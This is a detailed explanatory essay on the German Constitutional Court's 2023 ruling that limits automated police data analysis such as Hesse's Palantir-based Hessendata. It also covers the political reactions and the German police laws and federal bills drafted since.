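# The German Constitutional Court's 2023 Hessendata Judgment and the European Debate on AI Policing

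## The 2023 judgment and the standard it set

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) sets out when German police may use software to link their separate databases and search them together for connections, patterns or people. The Court, which sits in Karlsruhe, tests statutes against the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. On 16 February 2023 its First Senate decided two cases together, 1 BvR 1547/19 and 1 BvR 2634/20, and struck down police powers in Hesse and Hamburg, two of Germany's sixteen federal states (Länder), each of which has its own police law. The judges held that the constitution can allow automated data analysis, on conditions that become stricter the more the analysis intrudes on people's lives. Both sides later claimed the result as a victory.

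### Hessendata and the complaints

In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, a platform from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name Hessendata. § 25a of the Hessian police act, in force from 4 July 2018, gave the existing practice its own legal basis and was the first such power in any German state. Its drafters cited the NSU, a neo-Nazi group whose murders across Germany had exposed how poorly information moved between police systems.

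Hessendata drew automatically on three databases: POLAS, which holds law enforcement records; CRIME-ST, which holds material for future investigations; and ComVor, where officers log every case they handle. ComVor mattered most in the legal argument, because it also covers people who reported a crime, witnessed one or had a traffic accident. Police added the contents of seized phones, internal police messages and telephone traffic data, including the results of radio cell queries, which list the phones active in one mobile network cell. The platform had no internet connection, though officers could import social media data under a court order. At the hearing on 20 December 2022, the Hessian interior ministry reported 2,099 users and about 14,000 cases a year.

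Hamburg modelled § 49 of its police data act on the Hessian text. The provision took effect on 24 December 2019, but Hamburg's police had not used it by the time of the judgment. Hamburg's parliament had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" (*Datenauswertung*), mainly to make clear that self-learning software would not produce its own assessments.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German organisation that brings fundamental rights cases, coordinated both complaints. GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse* names three partners in the Hessian case: the Humanist Union, a data protection group from the Rhine-Main area, and a forum of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. GFF counts seven complainants in that case, including the lawyer Seda Başay-Yıldız and Silvia Gingold, a retired teacher whom the domestic intelligence service had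 watched since her youth. The judgment lists five. GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution* names four partners in the Hamburg case: the German Journalists' Union, the Humanist Union Hamburg, a law students' group and an association of democratic lawyers. It lists journalists, a defence lawyer and an activist as complainants. The Hessian complaint reached the Court on 2 July 2019 and the Hamburg one on 20 November 2020.

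### What the Court reviewed

Each provision gave police two powers. They could analyse stored data "in justified individual cases" to avert a danger to life, liberty, the security of the state and similar interests. They could also do so to prevent the offences listed in § 100a(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which are serious crimes for which investigators may tap telephones. In Hesse this preventive power accounted for 12,000 of the 14,000 yearly cases. The Court examined only the preventive power, and only its threshold for interference, meaning the facts that must exist before police may act.

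The complainants had withdrawn some of their wider objections, the Court had split off others in November 2022, and it declared most of the rest inadmissible. It did not decide whether the listed offences were grave enough, whether people had adequate means of learning about an analysis and contesting it, whether the safeguards sufficed for artificial intelligence, or whether the police respected the original purposes of their data. According to the full German text, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023), these objections were inadmissible because the complainants had not explained why existing data protection and police law did not already supply the protections they said were missing. The power to avert dangers therefore stayed in force, but the Court did not rule that it was sound in every respect.

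### Why searching stored data is an interference

Hesse and Hamburg both stressed that their police collected no new data. Hamburg compared using the software to an officer looking into a file with technical help. Hesse described it as a faster way of processing a clearly defined stock of lawful data.

German constitutional law recognises a right to informational self-determination, which lets people decide how others obtain and use their personal data. The Court held that police interfere with this right again when they use information beyond the occasion that justified collecting it, and that the state must justify the new use separately. This applies to everyone whose personal data enters the analysis, whether or not they are suspects.

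Police must justify most further uses under purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may be used for another only under set conditions. The same authority, pursuing the same task and protecting the same interests, may use old data as a lead without meeting the original threshold again. For a new purpose, the Court asks whether the constitution would allow police to collect the data afresh for that purpose by equally intrusive means. Police might therefore use a tapped call from a kidnapping inquiry to help prevent another kidnapping, but not a bicycle theft. The rule is stricter for recordings from private homes and data from remote computer searches, where every further use requires a danger of the kind that would have justified the original measure.

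At the second step, the Court disagreed with the two governments. It conceded that combining information from different sources is ordinary police work. But the judges reasoned that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, so their working hours limited what the state could find out. The software is designed to remove that limit. The Court called this a legitimate aim and accepted that automated data analysis is suitable and necessary for preventing serious crime. Yet the analysis can also produce knowledge that no single file contains, even profiles of a person's movements, habits and relationships. Producing that knowledge is a separate interference, in addition to the original collection and reuse of the data, and purpose limitation alone may not justify it.

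### What makes the interference severe

How much additional justification the state needs depends on how severely the measure restricts the right. The Federal Constitutional Court put the type and amount of data first among the factors that determine this severity. A legislature can lower the severity by admitting only data that the Land's own police collected, excluding biometric or social media data, restricting the analysis to suspects and their contacts, or requiring officers to add files by hand each time.

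The hearing showed what happens without such limits. The federal data protection commissioner explained that a single radio cell query yields around 100,000 pieces of data, and his Hessian counterpart reported that two years of these results were accessible. The Hessian ministry said that nobody in ComVor was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because a person became involved as soon as an officer recorded anything about them. Officers did not label data by origin, so no one could reliably filter out data from the most intrusive measures.

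The method of analysis also affects how serious the intrusion is. In a simple cross-check, an officer enters a name and the computer shows the matching entries. An open search starts without a term from a known case and looks for statistical anomalies, so the first suspicion comes from the software. The Court regarded open searches as more serious because they expose people to further investigation when they have given no cause for it. It entirely ruled out searching large stocks of personal data for unknown patterns when there is neither a concrete occasion for the search nor any legal limit on the method.

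The interference is more severe if the software is prone to error or risks discriminating, although the judges noted that automation can also prevent discrimination. Severity also increases if it is difficult to trace how the software reached a result, because mistakes are then harder to find and correct. The interference is less severe if the comparison takes seconds and a non-match triggers no police action. The Court attached no fixed weights to these factors. Accordingly, Brodowski (2024), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis*, notes the ambiguity of the balancing test as well as the guidance the ruling gives legislatures.

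### From severity to threshold

Severity settles two things: what facts police must have, and which interests they may protect. Three imagined statutes show how the scale works.

If a Land lets its police load any data and apply any method, the interference is potentially very serious, and the same conditions apply as for intrusive covert surveillance. Police may use the tool only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb, liberty, or the existence or security of the state. There must also be an identifiable danger (*konkretisierte Gefahr*), meaning that specific facts already point to a threat, though harm is not yet imminent. The facts must show what kind of incident is likely, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and that it involves particular people whom the police can identify well enough to target. Messages in which an identified man discusses attacking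 a railway station next month could meet this test, but general experience that attacks increase before elections could not.

A Land could restrict searches to a few named police databases, exclude data from intrusive surveillance, require every search to start from the facts of a case, and ban self-learning software and machine ratings of people. If these limits reduce the severity of the interference enough, the legislature may relax one of the two conditions, but not both. It can still require an identifiable danger and extend the power to less weighty matters, such as preventing a series of break-ins, provided these count as considerable offences. Or it can confine the power to threats against life and similar interests and let police act earlier, before they can tell who is involved or when.

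The last statute permits a tool that finds only what officers could realistically find by hand, such as one that runs a single name through a handful of registers. Purpose limitation alone may be enough for this tool, as it may be for one that identifies dangerous places and generates no information about persons. In both cases, police still need some ground for the search.

The limits count only if they are set by law, so a legislature that wants its police to act before an identifiable danger exists must itself settle the basic rules on data and methods. The police may fill in technical details, but the statute must oblige them to document and publish these. The Court reasoned that people seldom learn that software has analysed their data, so they seldom sue, and the administrative courts get little chance to clarify a vague rule. The Court left open whether a legislature must also restrict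 data and methods when it does require an identifiable danger.

### Self-learning systems and predictive policing

The judges considered self-learning systems, which they equated with artificial intelligence, potentially very intrusive, depending on their use. Such a system may refine the criminologically defensible search patterns that officers apply, or create new ones, and then combine the results in further steps. Its output can become so hard to verify that the state loses control of the technology. The Court also saw a risk of unnoticed manipulation or access by outsiders when software comes from private companies or foreign states, and a particular challenge in preventing discriminatory algorithms.

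The Court allowed police to use such systems, but only with special procedural safeguards, which it did not specify. A statute that lets police act before an identifiable danger exists must expressly exclude these systems. The Court treated predictive policing similarly. This is the use of data to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it. Forecasts about places are generally less serious, but the severity rises sharply when a machine rates how dangerous an individual is.

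The judges cited only one piece of EU case law on the difficulty of understanding machine learning: paragraph 195 of *Ligue des droits humains*, C-817/19, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The German judgment misdates the ruling to 2021; the CJEU's same-day press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), is dated 21 June 2022. The case concerned an EU directive on processing air passengers' booking data. As the passages in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* show, the CJEU held in paragraph 194 that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria excludes systems that change those criteria without human intervention or review. In paragraph 195 it warned that opaque technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which would deprive that person of an effective judicial remedy. The German judges adopted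 the point about opacity but did not cite the exclusion, which depended on the directive's wording. They derived their own conditions from the Basic Law.

According to GFF, Hesse's representatives repeatedly assured the Court that Hessendata used no artificial intelligence. This did not help them, because the judges assessed the severity of the interference by what the provisions legally allowed, not by what the software could do at the time or what the police intended. The Hesse and Hamburg provisions both left room for data mining, self-learning systems and ratings of individuals, and the software could have been upgraded to include them without a new vote in parliament. A legislature that wants to exclude a method therefore has to do so in the statute. Hamburg's change of wording failed for the same reason, as the judges found no discernible difference between "analysis" and "interpretation".

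Both provisions set almost no limits on data or methods, so they needed the strictest threshold, and neither came close to it. The phrase "justified individual cases" added little, because the Hessian interior minister had interpreted an individual case to include a whole "project" linked to an investigation. The list of offences also included preparatory acts, which can be punishable before anyone is in danger. At the hearing, Hesse described a narrower practice in which officers started from a suspected past offence and asked whether similar ones would follow. The Court thought a stricter law might start from this practice, but § 25a contained none of its restrictions.

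### The orders

The Court declared Hamburg's preventive power void with immediate effect because nothing suggested that the police planned to use it soon. It chose a milder remedy for Hesse because the police there used the power regularly but had not used it to its full extent. It declared the Hessian provision incompatible with the Basic Law but let it remain in force until new rules replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

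In the meantime Hessian police could run a preventive analysis only under these conditions:

- Specific facts supported the suspicion that someone had committed a particularly serious offence under § 100b(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure.
- The circumstances of that case led police to expect similar offences endangering life, limb, or the existence or security of the Federation or a Land.
- Officers explained in writing, each time, why these conditions held and why the data they used was suited to preventing the expected offence.
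- The analysis excluded information from home surveillance, remote searches, telephone tapping, traffic data, long-term observation, undercover officers and informants, and from comparably serious measures.

The Court based these conditions on the routine Hesse had described at the hearing and stated that they did not predetermine the new law. Hesse's parliament amended § 25a by an act of 29 June 2023, three months before the deadline.

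## How police, ministries, regulators and rights groups read the judgment

Both the complainants and the police found support in the 2023 judgment. GFF took it as proof that software like Hessendata needs strict limits and had been running without them. The detectives' union and the interior ministries of Bavaria and Hesse took it as confirmation that police could use the software once parliaments had rewritten the law. GFF and the union agree that the Court set conditions on the technology rather than banning it, but they disagree about how strict those conditions are.

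### A brake on data mining

GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* calls the technology "a wholly new level of intrusion". GFF argues that the analysis is an independent and serious infringement of fundamental rights, not just traditional police work with better equipment, and that the law must limit it accordingly. GFF worries most about people who never gave the police a reason to look at them, such as witnesses to an accident. Humanistische Union, GFF's partner in the Hamburg case, also counted the outcome as a success in its invitation to a talk by the Hamburg lawyer Britta Eder, *Big Data bei Polizei und Verfassungsschutz*.

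GFF's word "serious" is stronger than the Court's position, which was that severity depends on the data and the method. But for a platform with as few legal limits as Hessendata then had, GFF's description fits what the Court wrote.

The DSK is the joint conference of Germany's federal and Land data protection authorities, and the Court had heard its members in the proceedings. On 11 May 2023 it set out what the judgment requires of every police force and intelligence service, in *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023). The DSK wrote that general provisions in police and intelligence law are inadequate for complex methods of analysis, at least where these can be deeply intrusive. It said that such methods need their own statute, in which the legislature itself limits the data and the processing, and that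 police must apply existing provisions in conformity with the constitution.

The authorities extended the Court's reasoning to criminal investigations and the intelligence services, although the Court had decided only on preventive powers in two Länder. They did so because their inspections had shown that German agencies were already using complex analysis, sometimes with machine learning. Without calling for a ban, they asked politicians to check whether new laws were needed, and to write clear ones if they considered the technology necessary.

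Ulrich Kelber, then federal data protection commissioner, described one such case in a statement printed with the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 74. Sitzung* (2024), the record of a hearing in April 2024. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) kept a database of results from radio cell queries across Germany, with phone numbers, device identifiers, times and call lengths. The federal interior ministry justified the database with a general clause in the BKA's statute. Kelber thought it intruded as deeply as a dragnet search, in which police comb through records for everyone who fits a profile, and ordered the BKA to stop. A lawsuit against his order was pending in the Cologne administrative court when he wrote the statement.

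### A permission with instructions

The BDK, the union of German detectives, reacted within a day. In BDK's *Automatisierte Datenauswertung* (2023), its chairman Dirk Peglow acknowledged that the two provisions were unconstitutional, then turned to what the Court had allowed. He argued that all the Länder now had requirements from the highest court and should write them into their police laws as quickly as possible. He repeated the point on 3 March in *Keine Palantire für die Polizei* (2023), published in the union's magazine, der kriminalist. He wrote that the Court had made clear that automated data analysis for preventing serious crime is permissible, and that waiting could no longer excuse leaving detectives to fight criminal and terrorist networks "as they did 20 years ago".

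Bavaria had its own reason to read the ruling this way, having already bought VeRA, its version of the Palantir platform. On the day of the judgment its interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, said that "a constitutional design is expressly possible", as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports. He promised to add a provision to the Bavarian police act, limit access to specially trained officers, and not use VeRA until the state parliament had passed the law. GFF maintains that Bavarian police nevertheless used VeRA for at least a year without a legal basis. At the April 2024 hearing, members of parliament asked about a test operation in Bavaria. Clemens Arzt, a professor of police law in Berlin, objected in writing that police habitually overlook data protection law when they test new systems on real data.

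The permissive reading is well supported by the Court's decision and its president's explanation of it. According to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023), the Court's president, Stephan Harbarth, told the Länder that they could now give the further processing of stored data a constitutional legal basis. Even Kelber, who had given evidence on the dangers, called the judgment a "toolbox" for legislatures.

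But the BDK wrote in its editorial in der kriminalist that every Land was obliged to act, when the Court had left them the choice. Hamburg, for instance, had never used the power it lost and was free not to replace it. Summarizing the judgment as finding analysis "permissible" also leaves out that the Court had just struck down two laws permitting it.

### The dispute over Bundes-VeRA

The two readings soon led to a dispute over software for the federal police. Bavaria had put VeRA out to tender across Europe in January 2021. At the request of P20, the federal interior ministry's programme for modernising police IT, it worded the contract so that the federal government and other Länder could order the platform too. Bavaria asked for a proven product already on the market. Thirteen companies applied, and a joint panel of federal and Bavarian officials let three bid. One dropped out, a second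 could not yet meet several mandatory criteria, and Palantir won the contract in March 2022.

The federal version became known as Bundes-VeRA. The ministry first showed interest, then decided not to order it and to have P20 develop its own tool. On 27 November 2023 the conservative CDU/CSU, then in opposition, tabled a motion asking the government to reverse this and approve the software for the BKA and the Federal Police. On 22 April 2024 the Bundestag's interior committee heard the views of ten experts, nine of them in person, on the motion. The CDU/CSU had nominated all three witnesses who spoke for the police: Peglow, Klaus Teufele of the Bavarian criminal police office and Roland Wagner, vice-president of the Hessian police.

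Simone Ruf of GFF told the committee that approval from the ministry would change nothing, since neither federal force had a law that allowed such an analysis. In her written statement, she argued that the general clauses on data processing were too broad to justify such a serious interference. A provision in the Federal Police Act let officers check only whether a person was already on file. The rules on dragnet searches came closest, but in those searches the police look for people who match a profile fixed in advance, whereas data analysis can produce the profile itself. A further provision on comparing data in criminal investigations set so few conditions that it could justify only minor interferences.

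GFF had broad support on this point. Kelber agreed that no law covered VeRA or similar software, and warned against proceeding before one existed. The GdP, Germany's largest police union with more than 205,000 members, also wrote that parliament would have to amend both federal police statutes. Löffelmann, a former judge and prosecutor who teaches security law, found the ministry's decision easy to understand. In *Stellungnahme zum Antrag der Fraktion der CDU/CSU* (2024), he advised lawmakers to settle the legal requirements first instead of buying a product "in stock" that police might later be unable to use. The government eventually drafted the missing provisions, which rights groups criticised in Humanistische Union's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung*.

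With the legal gap largely conceded, much of the hearing was about Palantir. Kelber concluded from the Court's warning about private and foreign software that police should prefer a system of their own. Sebastian Hartmann, home affairs spokesman of the governing SPD, argued in *Nur ein digital souveränes Deutschland kann effektiv Gefahren abwehren* (2024) that Germany could avert dangers effectively only if it was digitally sovereign. Teufele replied that VeRA ran only in the Bavarian police's data centre and that an examination of its source code had found no back door. Ruf pointed out that the test reports were not public and that every update would require a new test.

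Peglow called the ministry's decision astonishing. He also wanted a German product but expected it to take many years. In BDK's *Bundes-VeRA* (2024), he therefore asked for commercial software to be used until it was ready. A CDU member challenged the industry representatives to name a date publicly. Christine Skropke of the security company secunet, part of a consortium of German firms, thought test operation could realistically begin in twelve months if the authorities did their part. Her company stood to gain from the contract. The police witnesses from Hesse and Bavaria also had an interest, since they were defending systems they had already bought.

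The GdP agreed only partly with the BDK. It welcomed the motion's aim and wanted police to be able to use a vendor's product in the short term. But it also believed P20 had the expertise to build the same functions, and asked what Bundes-VeRA would add to justify paying twice.

### How much Hessendata has helped

Police witnesses described a real problem in connecting information the authorities already hold. Wagner wrote that the man who drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016 was known to the authorities and that several data sources contained information about him, but nobody recognised the connections. Teufele complained that "the police only know after days what the police know", because officers have to query each system separately and compare the results by hand. The volume of data adds to the difficulty. Hesse's special unit against child abuse collected 83,000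 pieces of evidence in three years, and an average case came to 3.2 terabytes.

It is harder to establish whether Hessendata solves this problem. The usage figures that Hesse gave the Court in 2022 count analyses, but do not show how many led to an arrest, prevented an offence or drew police attention to uninvolved people. In 2024 Wagner put the number of officers with access at about 2,000 out of 20,000, roughly the same as before the judgment.

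Hesse cited individual cases as evidence of Hessendata's results. DW reports two from the court hearing. Police arrested a man suspected of blowing up cash machines after Hessendata showed that the same car had been near several crime scenes. They also used the platform to investigate the "Reichsbürger" network, some of whose members were accused of plotting to overthrow the government. Wagner described two more cases in his statement to the Bundestag.

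The first case began in November 2017, when the BKA alerted police in northern Hesse to Facebook posts by a 17-year-old in Eschwege. Officers seized 25 social media accounts with almost 250,000 chat messages. With Hessendata, five investigators and two interpreters sorted the material in three days. A search then turned up explosives and a video claiming responsibility, and the youth confessed to planning an attack.

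In the second case, police were investigating two men suspected of abusing a child together. The child could not say when the abuse had happened, and the men refused to talk. Officers loaded 61 seized items into Hessendata and found that both men had been within range of a wireless network named "Spain" at the same time. Location data in photographs placed the network on Mallorca, and emails and hotel bookings confirmed the trip. Police went on to uncover further abuse and removed a one-year-old foster child from another offender.

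These cases show clearly what the software can do with seized devices and accounts once police have a suspect, but they are weaker evidence for the power the Court struck down. In Wagner's account, neither breakthrough depended on searching the files of witnesses and bystanders, which made the old law so intrusive. The Eschwege case also predates any specific law in Hesse on automated data analysis. The cash machine case comes closer to supporting the power, because the software connected several crime scenes.

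GFF called the success stories anecdotal. Ruf wrote that nobody had shown whether the software or other investigative powers had produced the successes. She also wrote that Hesse's representatives had told the Court the software's main benefit was making existing databases clear and searchable, which she thought police could achieve without the riskier forms of analysis. Kelber said the BKA and Federal Police already had case-management systems that helped them link offences and offenders. When an AfD member invited Wagner and Peglow to answer the criticism, Wagner referred again to his two cases and Peglow described how ring binders were no longer enough to manage investigations. Neither cited an outside study or a comparison with investigations run without the software.

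Hesse could fairly reply that the Court had accepted the need. The judges agreed, as DW reports, that police face "ever larger data streams" in increasingly varied formats, above all in terrorism and organised crime. This settled whether a legislature may pursue this aim with this kind of tool, but the Court did not measure how well Hessendata works. The only independent test that police witnesses cited was by the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, which examined the source code of the Bavarian system in 2023. The institute found no weakness that would let data leak past the access controls or let outsiders in, but it did not assess whether the platform helps to prevent crime.

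### Whether new wording is enough

Wagner told the committee that Hesse's amendment of summer 2023 had "healed" the old provision, implying that the Court had found a defect in drafting. He said the new text followed the Court's requirements point by point, and that fewer officers had access the deeper an analysis went into the data. He added that the system logged every step and that the data protection officer of the Frankfurt police monitored its use.

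Ruf thought the new provision was longer but nearly empty, because it left the police to set most of the limits in their own administrative rules. Her second objection would apply even to a better text. The amended law excludes case files on uninvolved people from the analysis, but she called this a "pseudo-exclusion" because officers open a case file before they know who is involved in what, so the system cannot sort people reliably. She noted that asking the police what they have stored about you is enough to get your name into the system.

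Löffelmann's proposal faced the same difficulty. He proposed grading all police data in five categories, from information about no one in particular to recordings from private homes, and setting the threshold for each analysis one level above the sensitivity of the data, a rule that a parliament could write into law. Ruf welcomed the idea but told the committee that it would work only if the police could label their data. Kelber explained that some of these data were mixed together in the existing systems. He expected this to improve, and P20's planned common data store is meant to keep each authority's records within its own legal limits.

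The BDK had partly conceded the point in 2023, when Peglow wrote that the Länder needed to act "technically and legislatively". The police witnesses wanted the software to run while that work continued, whereas GFF opposed analysing any data that police could not yet separate. In June 2024 GFF returned to the Constitutional Court to challenge the amended Hessian law.

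## Legal scholars' criticisms and the German laws passed since

Since 2023, lawmakers across Germany have been writing the Court's conditions into police laws. The federal bills of 2026 closely follow its threshold for interference but do little to limit the data and methods police may use. Most scholars who criticise this outcome fault the lawmakers, but one early critic thought the 2023 judgment itself had asked for too much.

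### Whether the standard is workable

Karl-Heinz Ladeur, a Hamburg law professor, criticized the ruling in the June 2023 issue of InTeR, a German journal of innovation and technology law. In *Datenschutz in der „Gesellschaft der Netzwerke“*, Ladeur (2023) found so many different conditions in the judgment that he wondered what uses would remain for the police and how a legislature could write a workable rule. He thought the judges still reasoned as if society were pre-digital. He also noted that they had ruled a question about predictive policing inadmissible but then explicitly answered it.

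Ladeur saw the judgment as typical of German data protection law. Drawing on the legal scholar Hans Peter Bull, he argued that this law no longer separates the essential from the inessential. In his view, it grades its requirements ever more finely and produces statutory powers in a number and variety surely unique in the world.

Parliaments were still able to legislate after the judgment. Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026) describes a wave of legislation in the Federation and the Länder, well beyond the two Länder that had lost their provisions. The police in Hesse could also still use the platform under the Court's conditions, and about as many officers had access in 2024 as before the ruling. The federal bills give more support to Ladeur's complaint about complexity. Their main provision refers readers to three German statutes and an EU directive, and readers need two of those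 statutes just to work out whom the police may target.

A workable law may still be unconstitutional. Bäuerle notes that by September 2026 the Court had complaints before it against two of the new laws.

### Hesse, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia

The first concerns Hesse, whose police defended the amended § 25a to the Bundestag by saying that it follows the judgment point by point.

GFF filed its complaint in June 2024, two months after its lawyer Simone Ruf had presented two objections to the Bundestag. Her first was that the law leaves too much to the police's own administrative rules. The Court distinguishes technical details from the basic rules that a parliament must settle itself, and the judges will have to decide which of these Hesse's administrative rules cover. Her second objection was that police cannot reliably filter out uninvolved people. This concerns the state of police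 databases, which better drafting alone cannot fix.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, submitted an assessment of the Hessian law to the Court on 27 March 2026. In the assessment, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) criticise avoidable dependencies and vague provisions that leave the methods open. They also discuss the technology as an AI system with particularly high risks. In the first case, Hesse had assured the judges that Hessendata used no AI.

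Bavaria added Art. 61a to its police act to give the VeRA software a legal basis. The interior minister promised that only specially trained officers would use it, but the Court's standard mainly concerns what the statute allows officers to do with the software.

In its complaint of 23 July 2025, GFF tests the Bavarian provision against three related principles: Parliament must decide the essential questions itself, the law must be definite enough to bind the police, and people must be able to understand it. GFF pays particular attention to references to other statutes, including those of other legislatures. Such references can make a power hard to understand and its scope unstable. If a Land law uses a list of offences from a federal code, the Bundestag may be able to widen the Land's police powers by adding to the list, without any vote in the Land.

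According to Bäuerle, North Rhine-Westphalia was one of three pioneers of the technology, along with Hesse and Hamburg. GFF had challenged its law too, but the state amended the provision, and in February 2026 the Court declined to hear the complaint. The Court has therefore not assessed North Rhine-Westphalia's rules against the 2023 standard, and its refusal does not establish that they are constitutional.

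Hamburg could have done without the power it lost, but it wrote a new provision. In Baden-Württemberg, the interior committee recommended the government's bill on automated data analysis on 22 October 2025, according to the Landtag Baden-Württemberg's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen* (2025). The committee also proposed declaring dealt with a motion from the liberal FDP about the risks of Palantir's Gotham and the alternatives to it. Berlin's interior committee heard from the Land's data protection commissioner and other experts in September 2025, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/58* (2025). Lower Saxony has also taken up the power.

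### Copying the Court's limits

When a court gives detailed instructions, a parliament may be tempted to pass a broad power, wait for the judges to set its limits, and then copy those limits into the statute instead of working them out itself. German security law gives some grounds for this worry. Bäuerle counts almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies in which the Court, as in 2023, told lawmakers to improve the law but did not reject the instrument altogether.

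Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, blame the lawmakers. They think the Court gave a remarkably full explanation of ways to reduce the severity of the interference, and cannot understand why legislatures have used them so little. They think the most important way is to choose carefully which databases the software may search.

On 1 May 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz sent the federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a bill to strengthen digital investigative powers in police work, to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments. The government argued that police need automated data analysis to cope with growing volumes of data, especially in complex terrorism and organised crime cases, and to react quickly during an attack. It budgeted €20.7 million for licences, operation and maintenance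 in 2027, rising to €27 million a year by 2030.

The central provision, § 9b of the statute governing the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), covers the BKA's work as the central office for Germany's police forces. A companion bill before the Bundestag adds a similar power against international terrorism, and a third bill amends the Code of Criminal Procedure.

§ 9b covers all data the BKA may access for its tasks, subject to the purpose limitation rules in its statute. The BKA may not connect the software directly to internet services, or to registers outside the scope of the EU directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice. But officers may add internet data they have collected for an individual case and the results of targeted searches of other state registers, including automated searches. Other provisions of the bill forbid using data from home surveillance and remote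 computer searches to match biometric data or train software. § 9b contains no such ban and applies the general purpose limitation rules to these data.

An analysis may target suspects and people whom police expect to commit serious offences. It may also target possible witnesses, victims, contacts and informants, unless their own interests outweigh the need for the search. The Court had named a restriction to suspects and their contacts as one way to make the interference less severe, but the federal government did not adopt it.

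The federal provision allows the software to find links between cases, people, places and objects, classify and display them, discard unimportant information, weight search criteria and evaluate stored data statistically. Much of this list repeats the Hessian provision of 2018, which the Court found almost unlimited. But the federal provision omits the words "in particular", which had left the Hessian list open-ended.

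§ 9b does not mention self-learning systems, and the government describes the powers it grants as neutral towards technologies and products. Under the Court's reasoning, the section therefore permits such systems, because the Court assesses what a law allows, not what the police plan to do. Another clause expressly lets the BKA train self-learning systems on personal data if it needs unaltered data or if anonymising the data would take disproportionate effort. The BKA may also pass data to companies and certain bodies abroad for this purpose.

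**Threshold.** The bill follows the Court closely here. To prevent an offence, the BKA needs specific facts suggesting that a person will commit it within a foreseeable time and in a way that is already specific at least in kind. The offence must be on the list of serious crimes that justify telephone tapping. It must also threaten the state, life, limb or liberty, or property of significant value that the public has an interest in preserving. These conditions amount to an identifiable danger, although the bill does not use that term. To investigate a past offence, the BKA needs a suspicion based on specific facts, and the offence must be serious in the individual case. The 2023 judgment did not deal with criminal investigations.

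Under the bill, the BKA's president, a deputy or any BKA employee qualified to be a judge can order an analysis. The system must log each step and the person targeted. No court has to approve the analysis, although the bill normally requires a court order before the BKA may have an organization outside the EU search the internet for someone's face.

The federal government's bill combines a strict threshold with loose limits on data and methods. The Court expressly left open whether that combination is enough. Bergemann and Kinz are right that the bill makes little use of the Court's suggestions, but the government can answer that it chose the strict threshold instead, at least for prevention.

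### Discrimination, human control and remedies

Several critics are less concerned with the threshold than with what happens before and after an analysis. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, writes that officers looking for one piece of information in a large dataset may end up searching a much larger one, and that the federal bills do nothing to prevent this. She also finds that the bills leave questions about discrimination, human control and effective legal remedies unanswered.

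The Court had warned that preventing discriminatory algorithms from developing would be a particular challenge. § 9b requires the BKA to ensure that no such algorithms develop or come into use. It does not specify how the BKA should test for them, what error rates are acceptable or who outside the agency should check. This is the clearest example of a parliament being asked to copy the judgment without adding to it.

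§ 9b also forbids decisions that rest solely on an automated analysis and directly harm someone's legal position or seriously affect them. The ban may not apply if an officer makes the decision, even when the suspicion came from the software. For example, the software might link a man to two arms deals, and an officer who trusts the result might put him under observation. The Court treated suspicion generated by automated analysis as a reason for stricter conditions.

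On remedies, § 9b itself does not oblige the BKA to tell people that it has analysed their data. But the judges did not decide in 2023 which remedies the constitution demands or which safeguards AI requires. Some of what Rohrbach finds missing from the bills is therefore also absent from the judgment, and lawmakers would have had to work it out themselves.

### The pool behind the search

In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, Botta (2026) objects to the permanent pool into which police can copy databases to make them searchable together. The pool then also holds data on victims, witnesses and people with no connection to a crime. Botta considers creating it a separate interference with fundamental rights, which occurs before any officer enters a query. Debate about the new laws has concentrated on when police may run an analysis, and he argues that it has largely overlooked the storage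 that makes one possible. Neither the existing nor the planned powers specify which data police may add to the pool or how long they may keep it, and Botta argues that this is enough to make the powers unconstitutional.

The government can find a partial reply in the wording of § 9b, which allows the BKA to "merge" data, as well as analyse them, only if specific facts meet the threshold. Read literally, this would rule out keeping a pool of merged data ready for future cases. But § 9b does not say when the data must be separated again, and it allows their further use in criminal investigations. The provision on biometric matching, by contrast, requires the BKA to delete its data immediately afterwards unless they contain a concrete lead. Botta's point about the length of storage therefore stands even on the reading most favourable to the government.

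His argument would also change what the Court's scale measures. In 2023 the judges asked how deeply an analysis intrudes. If the data pool is a separate interference, even a modest search tool might need a stricter law because of the data it searches.

### The intelligence services

The 2023 judgment concerned police powers, so the data protection authorities themselves had to extend its reasoning to the intelligence services. interface, a Berlin think tank on technology policy, found that the services had been expanding their automated analysis for more than ten years without specific statutory rules or a public debate. It considered this a breach of the constitution's minimum requirements. It accepted that the judgment did not apply directly to the services, but saw it as an example of what limits could look like and urged lawmakers to add the missing rules in the coming reform of intelligence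 law.

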